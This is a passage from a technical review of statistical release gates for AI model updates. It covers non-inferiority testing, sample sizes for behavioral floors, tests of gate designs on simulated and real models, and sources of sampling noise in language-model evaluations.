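With five guardrails, $\beta$ at 20% and $\alpha_-$ at 1%, that is 3.2% instead of 3.3%, so a company can usually ignore the difference.

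Low power also affects users, because $\alpha$ limits the chance that a violating candidate passes the gate, not the share of released models that violate a floor. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates narrowly violate one floor and clear the rest easily, while the other half meet every floor. At the 5% level, the gate releases up to 25 violators. If the joint power is 80%, it also releases 400 sound models, and about 6% of the released models are bad. If the joint power is 1%, it releases only 5 sound models, and most of the released models are bad even though the gate keeps its statistical guarantee.

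### How many prompts each floor needs

The required number of prompts follows from the non-inferiority rule. Let $\sigma$ now stand for the standard deviation of the score on a single prompt, so that the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A candidate passes a floor with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\text{slack}\cdot\sqrt n}{\sigma} - z_{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the number of standard errors in the confidence bound. Setting this equal to $1-\beta/K$ for a gate with $K$ floors and solving for $n$ gives

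$$n = \frac{\sigma^2\left(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/K}\right)^2}{\text{slack}^2}.$$

In the 40-floor gate, the candidate's true rate is 96% and its slack is 1 percentage point, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384. With $\alpha$ at 5% and a target of 80% joint power, each floor may wrongly fail the candidate 0.5% of the time. The two $z$ values are 1.645 and 2.576, and $n$ is about 6,800.

| Design | Level per floor | Power per floor | Prompts per floor | Joint power |
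|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 floor | 5% | 80% | 2,400 | 80% |
| 40 floors, no correction | 5% | 80% | 2,400 | 0.01% if independent |
| 40 floors, power corrected | 5% | 99.5% | 6,800 | at least 80% |
| 40 floors, level and power corrected | 0.125% | 99.5% | 12,000 | at least 80% |

Dividing $\alpha$ by 40 would therefore require about 5,200 more prompts per floor, or more than 200,000 for the whole gate. The formula slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed because it uses the candidate's variance throughout. A test that uses the larger variance at the floor needs about 7,500 prompts instead of 6,800.

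Going from 40 floors to 400 raises the number of prompts needed per floor by only about 37%. Slack matters far more, because the formula squares it. If the candidate's true rate were 97% instead of 96%, each floor would need only about 1,300 prompts.

For a relative floor, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single prompt. Suppose the candidate and incumbent are equally good, the tolerance is 1 point, and their pass/fail results differ on 4% of the prompts. With 40 floors, a paired comparison then needs about 7,100 prompts per floor. If each model had a true rate of 96% and its own prompts, each floor would need about 13,700 prompts per model.

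Zhang and colleagues also derive a sample size that doesn't rely on a normal approximation:

$$n \ge \frac{W^2}{2\,\text{slack}^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(K/\beta)}\right)^2,$$

where $W$ is the width of the range of possible scores. For pass-or-fail answers, $W$ is 1, and the 40-floor gate would need about 81,000 prompts per floor. The number is so large because the formula guards against the largest variance that the range allows, whereas a model that passes 96% of prompts has a much smaller one. An exact binomial test avoids most of this cost for pass-or-fail answers and still does not depend on a normal approximation.

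### The dispute over the burden of proof

The choice between the upper and lower bound determines who has the burden of proof. The non-inferiority rule requires the developer to show that the candidate meets the floors, while the no-detected-harm rule passes the candidate unless someone shows that it doesn't meet them.

Precaution is a reason to use the lower bound. The people harmed by a false release usually have no say in it, while the developer controls the size and quality of the test. Counting uncertainty against the candidate gives the developer a reason to reduce it, whereas counting it in the candidate's favor makes a small test both cheaper and easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues accept that a valid non-inferiority gate can reject many sound candidates. Rather than switch to the upper bound, they recommend more informative paired data, a defensible tolerance, a better candidate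 or keeping the incumbent.

The harm from false blocks is a reason to use the upper bound. Under the non-inferiority rule with 400 prompts per floor, a model with a true rate of 96% on all 40 behaviors has practically no chance of release, and the incumbent that stays in use may never have had to pass such a gate. Requiring proof can also lead people to drop measures that need very large samples. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to make some metrics guardrails for this reason. If those metrics still influence the decision informally, nobody controls the risk of error.

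In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley (1998) responded to Berger and Hsu's (1996) work on comparing drug formulations, *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*. He argued that accepting a product as equivalent is a decision rather than purely an inference, and so requires stating how bad each mistake would be. In the simple trial he analyzed, this approach gave seriously different results from the usual significance tests.

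For a single floor, each rule implies how bad a false release is relative to a false block. Spotify points out that with a flat prior, which favors no value of the true effect, the Bayesian probability that a change is an improvement equals one minus the p-value. By the same reasoning, a candidate that just passes the non-inferiority rule at the 5% level has a 5% probability of violating the floor. Releasing it makes sense only if a false release is at most 19 times as bad as a false block, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. The point-estimate rule treats the two errors as equally bad. The no-detected-harm rule treats a false block as 19 times as bad as a false release, and a Bonferroni correction for 40 floors raises the ratio to 799. Few developers would deliberately choose a ratio of 799 for a serious harm. The calculation is rough because it ignores earlier evidence about the model and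 treats tiny and large violations as equally bad.

A company can also use different rules for different behaviors. Spotify requires proof for its guardrails but tests other important metrics only for deterioration. Schultzberg and colleagues call this pragmatic because the weaker test needs no margin, so non-technical staff don't have to choose one. They acknowledge that failing to detect deterioration is not evidence that none occurred.

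A developer can resolve much of the dispute by setting a tolerance in advance and collecting enough data. With 400 prompts, the lowest passing score is 93.25% under the upper-bound rule and 97% under the lower-bound rule. With 6,800 prompts, those scores are about 94.6% and 95.4%. A model with a true rate of 96% then passes a given floor almost every time under either rule, and one with a true rate of 94% passes the upper-bound rule only about one time in 40. If the developer wants to release models that are exactly at 95%, it can set a tolerance of 1 point and require the data to show that the true rate is at least 94%. Giving a model at 95% on all 40 floors an 80% chance of passing every one takes about 8,500 prompts per floor.

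This solution depends on the tolerance reflecting how much harm users can accept. Zhang and colleagues warn against setting it to match the uncertainty of the candidate the developer hopes to release, because a wide enough tolerance would let almost any model pass. The solution also depends on the developer collecting enough data, which is harder when experts have to write the prompts or grade the answers. With 300 prompts per floor, the minimum in the Chinese standard, a candidate would need a true rate of about 99% on every behavior to have an 80% chance of passing all 40 non-inferiority tests of a 95% floor. With so little data, the choice of rule still has large consequences, and the developer has to justify it by comparing the harm of a false release with that of a false block.

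## Tests of release rules on simulated and real models

To measure how often a release rule errs, a researcher needs to know the candidates' true scores. In a simulation, the researcher sets those scores and can identify every wrong decision, but the results apply only to the simulated conditions. With real models, a researcher can set aside a large labeled data set and treat the scores on it as the true ones. This captures how real models fail, but only on tasks with plenty of labels. A developer who applies a release rule to a product usually has neither kind of true score and sees only which versions the rule blocked.

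### Simulated gates with 1, 8 and 32 slices

Zhang and colleagues tested the pass rules mainly on synthetic scores rather than on language models. On each simulated test case, the candidate scored 20 points higher or lower than the incumbent. The probability of each outcome determined the true change on a slice. The tolerance was 2 points. The gates had 1, 8 or 32 slices with 128, 512 or 2,048 cases each, and they ran every combination 20,000 times.

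The safe candidate was truly 1 point better than the incumbent on every slice, which gave it 3 points of slack. The table shows how often it passed the non-inferiority gate, which used exact binomial tests.

| Cases per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices | 32 slices, α divided by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% | 0.00% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

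The product formula explains the fall from 96.0% to 23.9%. With 512 cases, the slack is about 3.4 standard errors, but requiring the lower bound to clear the floor uses up 1.645 of them. The exact chance of passing one slice is about 95.6%, so the chance of passing all 32 is about 0.956^32, or 24%. About three times out of four, the gate therefore blocks a model that is better than the incumbent on every slice.

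Dividing α by 32 is unnecessary, and with 512 cases it lowers the chance of passing one slice to about 65% and the chance of passing all 32 to about one in a million. The division has little effect with 2,048 cases.

The harmful candidate was truly 2.2 points worse than the incumbent on one slice and 8 points better on any others. With 512 cases per slice, the rules released it at these rates:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
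|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Non-inferiority, α divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The no-detected-harm gate became looser as slices were added because Zhang and colleagues divided its α by the number of slices. The non-inferiority gate stayed below its 5% limit throughout, as the proof for the intersection-union test guarantees.

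The figure of 99.7% is less serious than it sounds because this candidate exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, and 512 cases are too few to distinguish a drop of 2.2 points from one of 2.0. Larger drops are more informative. By the binomial formula, the no-detected-harm rule in the 32-slice gate would release a candidate with a 4-point drop, twice the tolerance, about 77% of the time, and one with a 6-point drop about 5% of the time.

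The same calculation makes the point-estimate rule look better than the table does. With 512 cases and 32 slices, the rule would release the safe candidate about 99% of the time and a candidate with a 4-point drop only about 1% of the time. It offers little protection against violations that barely exceed the tolerance, but a developer who accepts those might reasonably prefer it to a non-inferiority gate that blocks three in four good models. The rule performs this well only because the safe candidate has so much slack, unlike the model in the earlier 40-floor gate.

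### When slices share test cases

In the main simulations, the errors on different slices were independent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 32-slice gate simulation with some or all of the random variation shared across slices, as if the same test case lowered the score on every slice. With 512 cases per slice, the safe candidate passed all 32 slices in 24.2% of trials when the slices shared no cases, 62.7% when they shared half, and 95.7% when they shared all of them.

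The last figure is nearly equal to the chance of passing a single slice, because the safe candidate then gets identical results on all 32 slices. The false release rate under the non-inferiority rule stayed between 2.8% and 2.9%.

Few developers could share test cases to this extent, because most behaviors need their own prompts. Even when a tester grades the same answers for several qualities, such as accuracy and tone, some answers will fail on one quality but not another.

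### Choosing among many candidates

A developer rarely tests just one model. Training produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the developer may want to run them all through the gate and release any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with up to 100 candidates, all of which truly violated a 2-point tolerance by 0.05 points, and each of which had its own 2,048 test scores. When the rule was to release any candidate that passed a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, 97.5% of the searches over 100 candidates ended in a false release.

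A single candidate passes about 3.6% of the time, so the chance that at least one passes is about 17% with 5 candidates, 52% with 20 and 97.5% with 100. Dividing α by the number of candidates lowered that chance to 3.0% for 100 candidates.

Two other methods keep false releases to at most 5%. The developer can fix an order for the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. A violating candidate can then pass only if the first violator in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Or the developer can choose one candidate using separate development data and test only that one on fresh prompts.

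The 40-floor gate needed about 6,800 prompts per floor for a joint power of 80%. Correcting for 100 candidates would raise that to about 13,200, a large increase but still less than double. Choosing a candidate on development data avoids this increase, but the development data also take resources, and a poor choice wastes the test.

The simulated candidates had independent scores, which probably exaggerates the problem. Checkpoints from the same training run behave alike and tend to pass or fail together, so 100 of them give fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky result.

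Searching can also find a model that meets the floors when the obvious candidate does not. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the full update gained 14 points on seven slices and lost 6 points on an eighth, where only a 1-point loss was allowed. They then mixed the old and new models' weights (the numbers learned in training). Using one proportion throughout the model allowed a true average gain of 1.9 points without violating the floor, and using different proportions for two parts of the model raised that to 6.7 points. A developer who tried only the full update would have seen a conflict between the eighth slice and the other seven, but much of that conflict came from the narrow choice of candidates.

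Measurement noise removed much of the advantage of letting the two parts differ. With 2,048 cases per slice, searches over 441 candidates released models with an average gain of 4.8 points when the parts could differ and 1.3 points when they couldn't. With 128 cases, the gains were only 1.0 and 0.7 points, because the search had to stay well above the floor when the test was small. None of the nine versions of this experiment produced a harmful release in 4,000 trials. But the researchers designed the example so that the harm came from one part of the model, and they do not claim that real networks can be separated this way.

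### A gate that no digit classifier could pass

Zhang and colleagues also ran their full procedure on real but very small neural networks that read handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice, and the tolerance was a 3-point loss of accuracy on any digit. In one experiment, they continued training the incumbent on only the digits 0 to 4. It became much worse at reading the other digits, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. In a second experiment, they continued training on all ten digits, and accuracy rose to 95.9%. They ran each experiment five times, using development data every time to choose a mixture of the old and new models as the proposal.

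The gate blocked all ten proposals. The mixtures in the second experiment had average accuracies of 95.4% to 95.7%, higher than the incumbent's, but the test set contained only 35 to 37 images of each digit.

With so few images, the gate could not have released anything. It used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a confidence bound from the range of possible scores alone. On each image, the difference between the two models' scores is −1, 0 or +1, so the range has a width of 2. With 36 images and α at 5%, the lower bound lies below the measured change by

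$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{36}} \approx 0.408,$$

or about 41 points. To keep the bound above −3 points, the candidate would have had to improve by about 38 points on every digit. If the incumbent already reads more than 90% of the examples of a digit correctly, even a perfect classifier can improve by less than 10 points. Ten blocks in ten attempts therefore say nothing about whether accuracy on one digit conflicts with accuracy on another.

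Setting the same expression equal to 0.03 and solving for the number of images gives about 6,658 per digit, but the whole data set has only 1,797 images. Even 6,658 per digit would be too few for a reliable release, because a candidate with no measured change would only just pass. A candidate truly as accurate as the incumbent would measure slightly worse about half the time on each digit, so it would rarely pass all ten.

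As with the earlier sample-size formula, much of this requirement comes from allowing for the largest possible variance. If the two models disagreed on only 4% of the images, about 120 images per digit would bring the bound within the tolerance under a normal approximation. That figure is rough because the models would disagree on only about five of the 120 images, but it is less than one-fiftieth of the requirement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a specialized paired test might have done better, and they left the gate unchanged after seeing it fail.

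They also simulated how much pairing can help. When both models' scores rose and fell together on almost every case, comparing the models on the same 256 cases gave a variance about 200 times smaller than comparing them on separate cases. They deliberately chose this near-perfect match, and pairing would usually help less with real models.

### Paying for labels only where two models disagree

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds on the same idea. If the old and new models give the same answer to a question, the update can't have changed the score on it, whatever the correct answer is. Accuracy therefore can't change by more than the share of questions on which the two models disagree. A tester can measure that share by running both models on ordinary traffic, without knowing any correct answers.

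The audit, called DISCERN, has two stages. In the first, it tracks an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. If the bound falls below the tolerance, the update passes without any labeling. Otherwise, in the second stage, people label a random sample of the disagreements. If they label half of them, each labeled one counts double, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The audit passes the update when the upper bound on the loss of accuracy is below the tolerance, which is a non-inferiority rule, and raises an alarm when the lower bound is above zero.

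Balachandran uses a confidence sequence, which lets a tester check the results after every case and stop as soon as they are clear. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals. With at least the stated probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, however long the test continues. An ordinary 95% confidence bound doesn't allow repeated checking, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a chance result that makes the candidate look better than it is.

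He replayed the audit on 715 pairs of old and new classifiers for text, documents and images. The updates ranged from harmless ones, such as retraining with a new random seed or storing the weights at lower precision, to damaging ones, such as training on partly corrupted labels. For each pair, he measured the true change in accuracy on a labeled pool containing a quarter of the data. In 4,290 replays, the intervals missed the true value only once, although the method allowed misses in 5% of them. The audit raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 replays with a true loss of at least 2 points, and in none of the 2,406 replays where the update did no harm.

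With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of updates within that tolerance finished without any labels. Audits of updates with disagreement rates above 1% needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the tester labeled every case. The theory predicts this kind of reduction because, up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows with $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$ for the audit and with $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ for uniform labeling, where $\rho$ is the disagreement rate and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Balachandran also proves that no method with the same guarantee can improve on the audit's rate.

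A low error rate in such a test is less reassuring than the number of replays suggests, because many replays drew on the same pools of data. One miss in 4,290 also shows the intervals were wider than they had to be, so some audits probably ran longer than necessary.

Balachandran repeated the test with 70 pairs of small language models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The intervals missed the true value in 3 of 140 replays, and the audit detected about 92% of losses of at least 2 points with no false alarms. These models only classified text, for example by topic or as positive or negative.

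When a gate has several slices, Balachandran divides the error allowance among them so that all the verdicts are correct together with the stated probability. This helps a developer who wants to report that an update is safe overall but worse for one language. In 72 audits with eight slices each, the method found 89% of the slices with deliberately introduced losses and raised three false alarms.

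The method's guarantee doesn't cover most behavioral floors, because it requires a score that depends only on the model's answer and the correct label. Balachandran explicitly excludes open-ended text that a judge evaluates. Two chatbots almost never produce the same paragraph, so if a tester compared their exact wording, they would disagree on nearly every prompt and the saving would disappear. A tester could compare refusals instead, but then someone or something has to decide what counts as a refusal, and may decide wrongly.

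The guarantee also assumes that the mix of questions stays the same during the audit. When Balachandran made the mix drift, the intervals missed a changing target value in 6.4% of replays with gradual change and 15.9% with sudden bursts. In a further set of replays, restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 0.01% of the restarted windows with gradual change and 6.5% with sudden bursts.

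### How many real improvements a strict gate rejects

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested an acceptance gate on real data where most updates were true improvements, so the results can show which improvements a strict rule rejects. The gate uses a single score rather than a list of floors, and accepts an update only if the data indicate an improvement of more than half a percentage point.

The gate typically divides 1,800 labeled examples into three parts. It uses two parts to select the best of 173 candidate updates, scores that candidate on the third, and repeats until it has used each part once for scoring. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update if the 5th percentile of the estimated gain is above the half-point margin. An accepted update counts as a false improvement if it is no better than the old model on data the gate did not use.

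Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the common practice of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. Across five collections, one synthetic and four made up of 76 real data sets and clinical tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates accepted under the common practice were false improvements. With BRIDGE, the share was at most 1.7%. Under the common practice, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements when the validation score rose by half a point or less, compared with at most 4% when it rose by more than 2 points.

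These are shares of accepted updates, so they depend partly on how many good updates reached the gate and are not comparable with the 5% limit on a non-inferiority test.

BRIDGE also rejected many real improvements. On 11 data sets not used to develop the gate, the simple rule accepted 59.5 updates per 100 decisions that truly gained more than half a point, while BRIDGE accepted 24.9. BRIDGE rejected the rest because the evidence was too weak, and a developer who saw only the rejections might easily have thought that the model had stopped improving.

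Two rules that set aside a fixed part of the data for the final decision accepted even fewer such updates, 13.4 and 16.2 per 100 decisions, because less of the data counted toward each decision. Their rates of false improvements were similar. Reusing all the data in rotation therefore helps when labels are scarce.

Sunaryono also added the parts of the gate to the simple rule one at a time. The lower bound reduced false improvements more than the margin or using separate data for selection and scoring, except on the clinical tasks, where it tied with the margin. On the 11 new data sets, BRIDGE had a false-improvement rate of 1.1%. A version that kept the bound and the margin but selected and scored on the same data had a rate of 2.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

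This is much milder than the 97.5% in the simulated search over 100 candidates. Sunaryono's test measured a different quantity, and its candidates were mostly different mixtures and thresholds of the same few models, so their errors were closely related. The effect of selection became clearer when he enlarged the search to 11,249 candidates in another collection, where the version that reused its data had a rate of 9.2% and BRIDGE had 3.4%.

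The clinical tests covered 12 tasks, such as identifying people with kidney disease from survey answers, with 200 repeated decisions on each. Sunaryono scored the updates by net benefit, in which one correctly flagged patient here offsets four false alarms. False improvements made up 20.0% of the updates that the simple rule accepted and none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted.

But the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all 453 false improvements came from two American health surveys. Treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 40.3 points for the reduction. Treating the sources as independent gives an interval of 0.0 to 31.9 points and a p-value of 0.17. The second calculation is more credible because tasks from one survey share respondents. Repeating a decision 200 times on the same task adds little information about how the gate would perform at another hospital.

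The clinical run was a second attempt, after an earlier one with a different score failed Sunaryono's preset criterion. Part of the benefit came from correcting an old model whose decision threshold didn't suit the clinical purpose. The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and about two-thirds of the additional flags were false alarms. With balanced accuracy as the score, even the simple rule accepted almost no false improvements, so the gate had almost nothing to correct. All the real data were tables of patient records and similar variables, and Sunaryono leaves language models to future work.

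### Fixed thresholds in two working gates

Gates built by engineers for language-model applications tend to be simpler. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a system that used GPT-4.1 to sort customer-support and IT tickets. The gate compared each new prompt with the existing one on 60 tickets per data set and applied fixed thresholds. A policy violation, such as asking a customer for a password, could block a release regardless of the other scores.

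To test the gate, Maiorano damaged the prompt in two ways and tried each version on both kinds of ticket. The gate blocked all four combinations. Removing the safety instructions reduced the share of answers that followed policy from 96.7% to zero on the customer tickets and from 93.3% to zero on the IT tickets. Drops this large are obvious without statistics, and 60 tickets were more than enough to detect them.

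One of the other two blocks is much less convincing. A prompt altered to bias the sorting lowered the policy score on IT tickets from 93.3% to 91.5%, or about one more violation. The share of tickets handled successfully also fell by about 3 points. Differences of this size are common even when the prompt stays the same. With the original prompt, the policy score ranged from 94.0% to 96.5% across three samples of 200 IT tickets. On customer tickets, the share handled successfully ranged from 11.0% to 21.5%. The gate was right to block the biased prompt, because Maiorano had made it worse on purpose, but it could easily have blocked a harmless one on the same evidence. The experiment did not include a harmless change, so it cannot show how often that would happen.

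*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, a companion case study, follows a marketing assistant through 38 test runs over four weeks. Each version had to meet five thresholds, including 95% on safety tests and 80% on citing evidence where a question required it. The set of test scenarios grew from 59 to 133. Two early versions failed badly enough to be rejected immediately. The gate would have released both without the requirement to cite evidence.

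As with the sabotaged prompts, this is good evidence that a small test catches severe failures. It is weak evidence about small failures, because nobody measured the true scores of the versions that passed. With these sample sizes, narrow misses would probably often be due to chance. A version with a true safety pass rate of 96% would fall below the 95% threshold in about 28% of tests, even if all 133 scenarios tested safety.

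This gate limits the harm from such a miss by automatically rejecting a version only if a score falls below 70% of its threshold, which for safety means 66.5%. Engineers review any version that misses a threshold by less. A sound version would practically never score below 66.5% by chance, so an unlucky sample leads to a delay rather than an automatic rejection. Making the right decision after that still depends on the engineers working out why the version missed its threshold.

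## Measurements of sampling noise in language-model evaluations

The calculations for the 40-floor gate assume 400 unrelated prompts with one answer to each. Many real tests use translations or rewordings of the same request, or collect several answers to each prompt, which can change the standard error a lot. Most of the measurements come from mathematics and programming tests, so applying them to behavioral floors is partly extrapolation.

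### Variation between prompts and between answers

A model may pass some prompts every time, fail others every time, and waver on the rest. If $p_i$ is the probability that it passes prompt $i$, the variance of a single score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{between answers}}.$$

If the tester collects $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts and averages them, the standard error is

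$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]/K}{n}}.$$

New prompts reduce both parts, repeated answers only the second.

Suppose a model always passes 92% of possible prompts and passes the other 8% half the time. Its true pass rate is 96%. The variance is 0.0184 between prompts and 0.0200 between answers to the same prompt, for a total of 0.0384. With 400 prompts and one answer each, the standard error is 0.98 points. Ten answers per prompt lower it to 0.71, and adding more answers per prompt cannot bring it below 0.68. With 4,000 different prompts and one answer each, the standard error would be 0.31 points for the same total number of answers.

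Rerunning a test on the same prompts therefore makes the test look more precise than it is. If the tester drew 42 wavering prompts by chance instead of the expected 32, the model would average 94.75% on the test no matter how many times it was rerun, and would appear to truly violate a 95% floor.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A language model then labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of the requests received more than one label over the five attempts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. Some of these differences came from inconsistent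 labeling.

Most prompts thus got the same label every time, much as in the example above, where about 7.5% would change over five attempts. Labels changed mostly on ambiguous topics. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, so repeated answers would help with some floors much more than others.

Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is good advice for someone who needs the right label for every prompt. But a floor applies to an average, where chance errors on different prompts partly cancel, and a tester who can collect more answers usually gains more by adding prompts than by sampling the same ones again.

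### Wang's measurements and the rule of thumb for two models

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models that had answered the same questions. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data included about 1,000 answers per problem from each model.

In these paired comparisons, variation between answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

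Wang also found that the total noise was predictable. For two models of similar ability with one answer per question,

$$SE(A-B) \approx SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the two models were tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt 2$ times as large. Wang explains the rule with a statistical model in which each question's pass probability is the same for both models and follows a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, which puts most questions near 0% or 100%. Half of each model's per-question variance of $p(1-p)$ then comes from differences between questions, and half from randomness in the answers. Pairing cancels the variance from the questions, and the variance from the two models' answers adds up to $p(1-p)$.

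HumanEval is a small test, with 164 programming problems. When two models each solve about half of them, the difference between their scores must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant if the tester uses neither pairing nor repeated answers. Using either one lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between answers, even though it takes less compute than averaging repeated answers. At a lower temperature, the model may always pass a prompt that it passes 60% of the time at normal temperature, and always fail one that it passes 40% of the time. The variation then lies between prompts, and averaging repeated answers to each prompt can't reduce it. Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the answers at a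 temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis makes no correction for related questions. The rule of thumb may not hold for refusals or sycophancy, where retraining can change which prompts a model fails, so it needs checking before it is used there.

### Related prompts and the clustered standard error

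Miller's 2024 paper is the origin of much current practice in this area, although he took the methods from older statistics and social science. When prompts come in related groups, he recommends the clustered standard error:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on prompt $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of prompts within a group. A pair adds to the error if both scores are above average or both are below. If scores within a group are unrelated, the pairs' contributions roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If scores within a group are identical, each group counts as a single prompt.

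In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary standard error for RACE-H and 3.05 times for DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

For groups of equal size $m$, survey statisticians use a simpler formula. The variance grows by a factor of

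$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

called the design effect, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same group. The MGSM ratio implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. Suppose a tester builds a 400-prompt test from 40 requests in ten languages each. With the same correlation, the design effect is about 3.5, and the 400 prompts are worth about 113 unrelated ones. For a model with a true rate of 96%, the standard error rises from 0.98 to 1.84 points.

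Reworded prompts can add even less information. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which creates school mathematics problems by filling templates with different details. For a small mathematics model, $\rho$ was about 0.74 across problems from the same template. At that value, 400 prompts from 40 templates give only as much information as 52 unrelated prompts. Grouping mattered less for software tasks from the same code repository, where $\rho$ was about 0.04, so 400 prompts in groups of ten would give as much information as about 300 unrelated ones.

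Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals stayed about the same width, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

With so few groups, even a correction for grouping can fail, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. Estimating $\rho$ from other data and widening the intervals to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated tests. A developer who has scored earlier models on the same floor may therefore be able to correct the intervals for a new test better by estimating $\rho$ from the old results than by using the new results alone.

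### When pairing helps

For a relative floor, Miller gives the variance of the difference measured in a paired comparison as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' average scores on a given prompt. The covariance is positive when both models find the same prompts hard.

If both models pass inconsistently on the same 8% of prompts and always pass the rest, pairing their results by prompt lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.39 to 1.00 points with 400 prompts. The remaining error comes only from variation between answers to the same prompt, so sampling ten answers per prompt lowers the standard error to 0.32 points, the same as using 4,000 new prompts with one answer each. Repeated answers did little to reduce the error for the absolute floor.

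The gain from pairing disappears if the models fail on different prompts. If each model always fails a different 4% of the prompts and always passes the rest, the paired standard error is 1.41 points, slightly worse than with separate prompts. Real models usually fall in between. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models of similar accuracy on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Pairing reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, a useful improvement but a smaller one than Wang's rule predicts.

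An absolute floor gets no such benefit, because unusually hard prompts lower the candidate's score but not the floor. A developer who knows the incumbent's true score from a much larger test could estimate the candidate's score by adding the paired difference to the incumbent's. But by Wang's rule, with one answer per prompt, that difference is about as noisy as the candidate's own score, so this method doesn't reduce the noise without repeated answers.

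### Repeated runs at fixed settings

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much the scores of AI agents, which use tools over many steps, vary between runs. It tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, running each ten times on the same 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. These standard deviations are roughly in line with the 1.2 to 1.5 points that Wang's Beta model implies for these scores.

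With one answer per prompt, the binomial standard error already includes this variation between runs, along with the variation between prompts. For these tests, it is 1.7 to 2.2 points. Adding the spread between runs to this standard error counts the same noise twice, and reporting only that spread leaves out the variation from the choice of prompts.

The scores still varied at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word and in theory repeats itself exactly. One combination's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The temperature also changed what the test measured. With one type of agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

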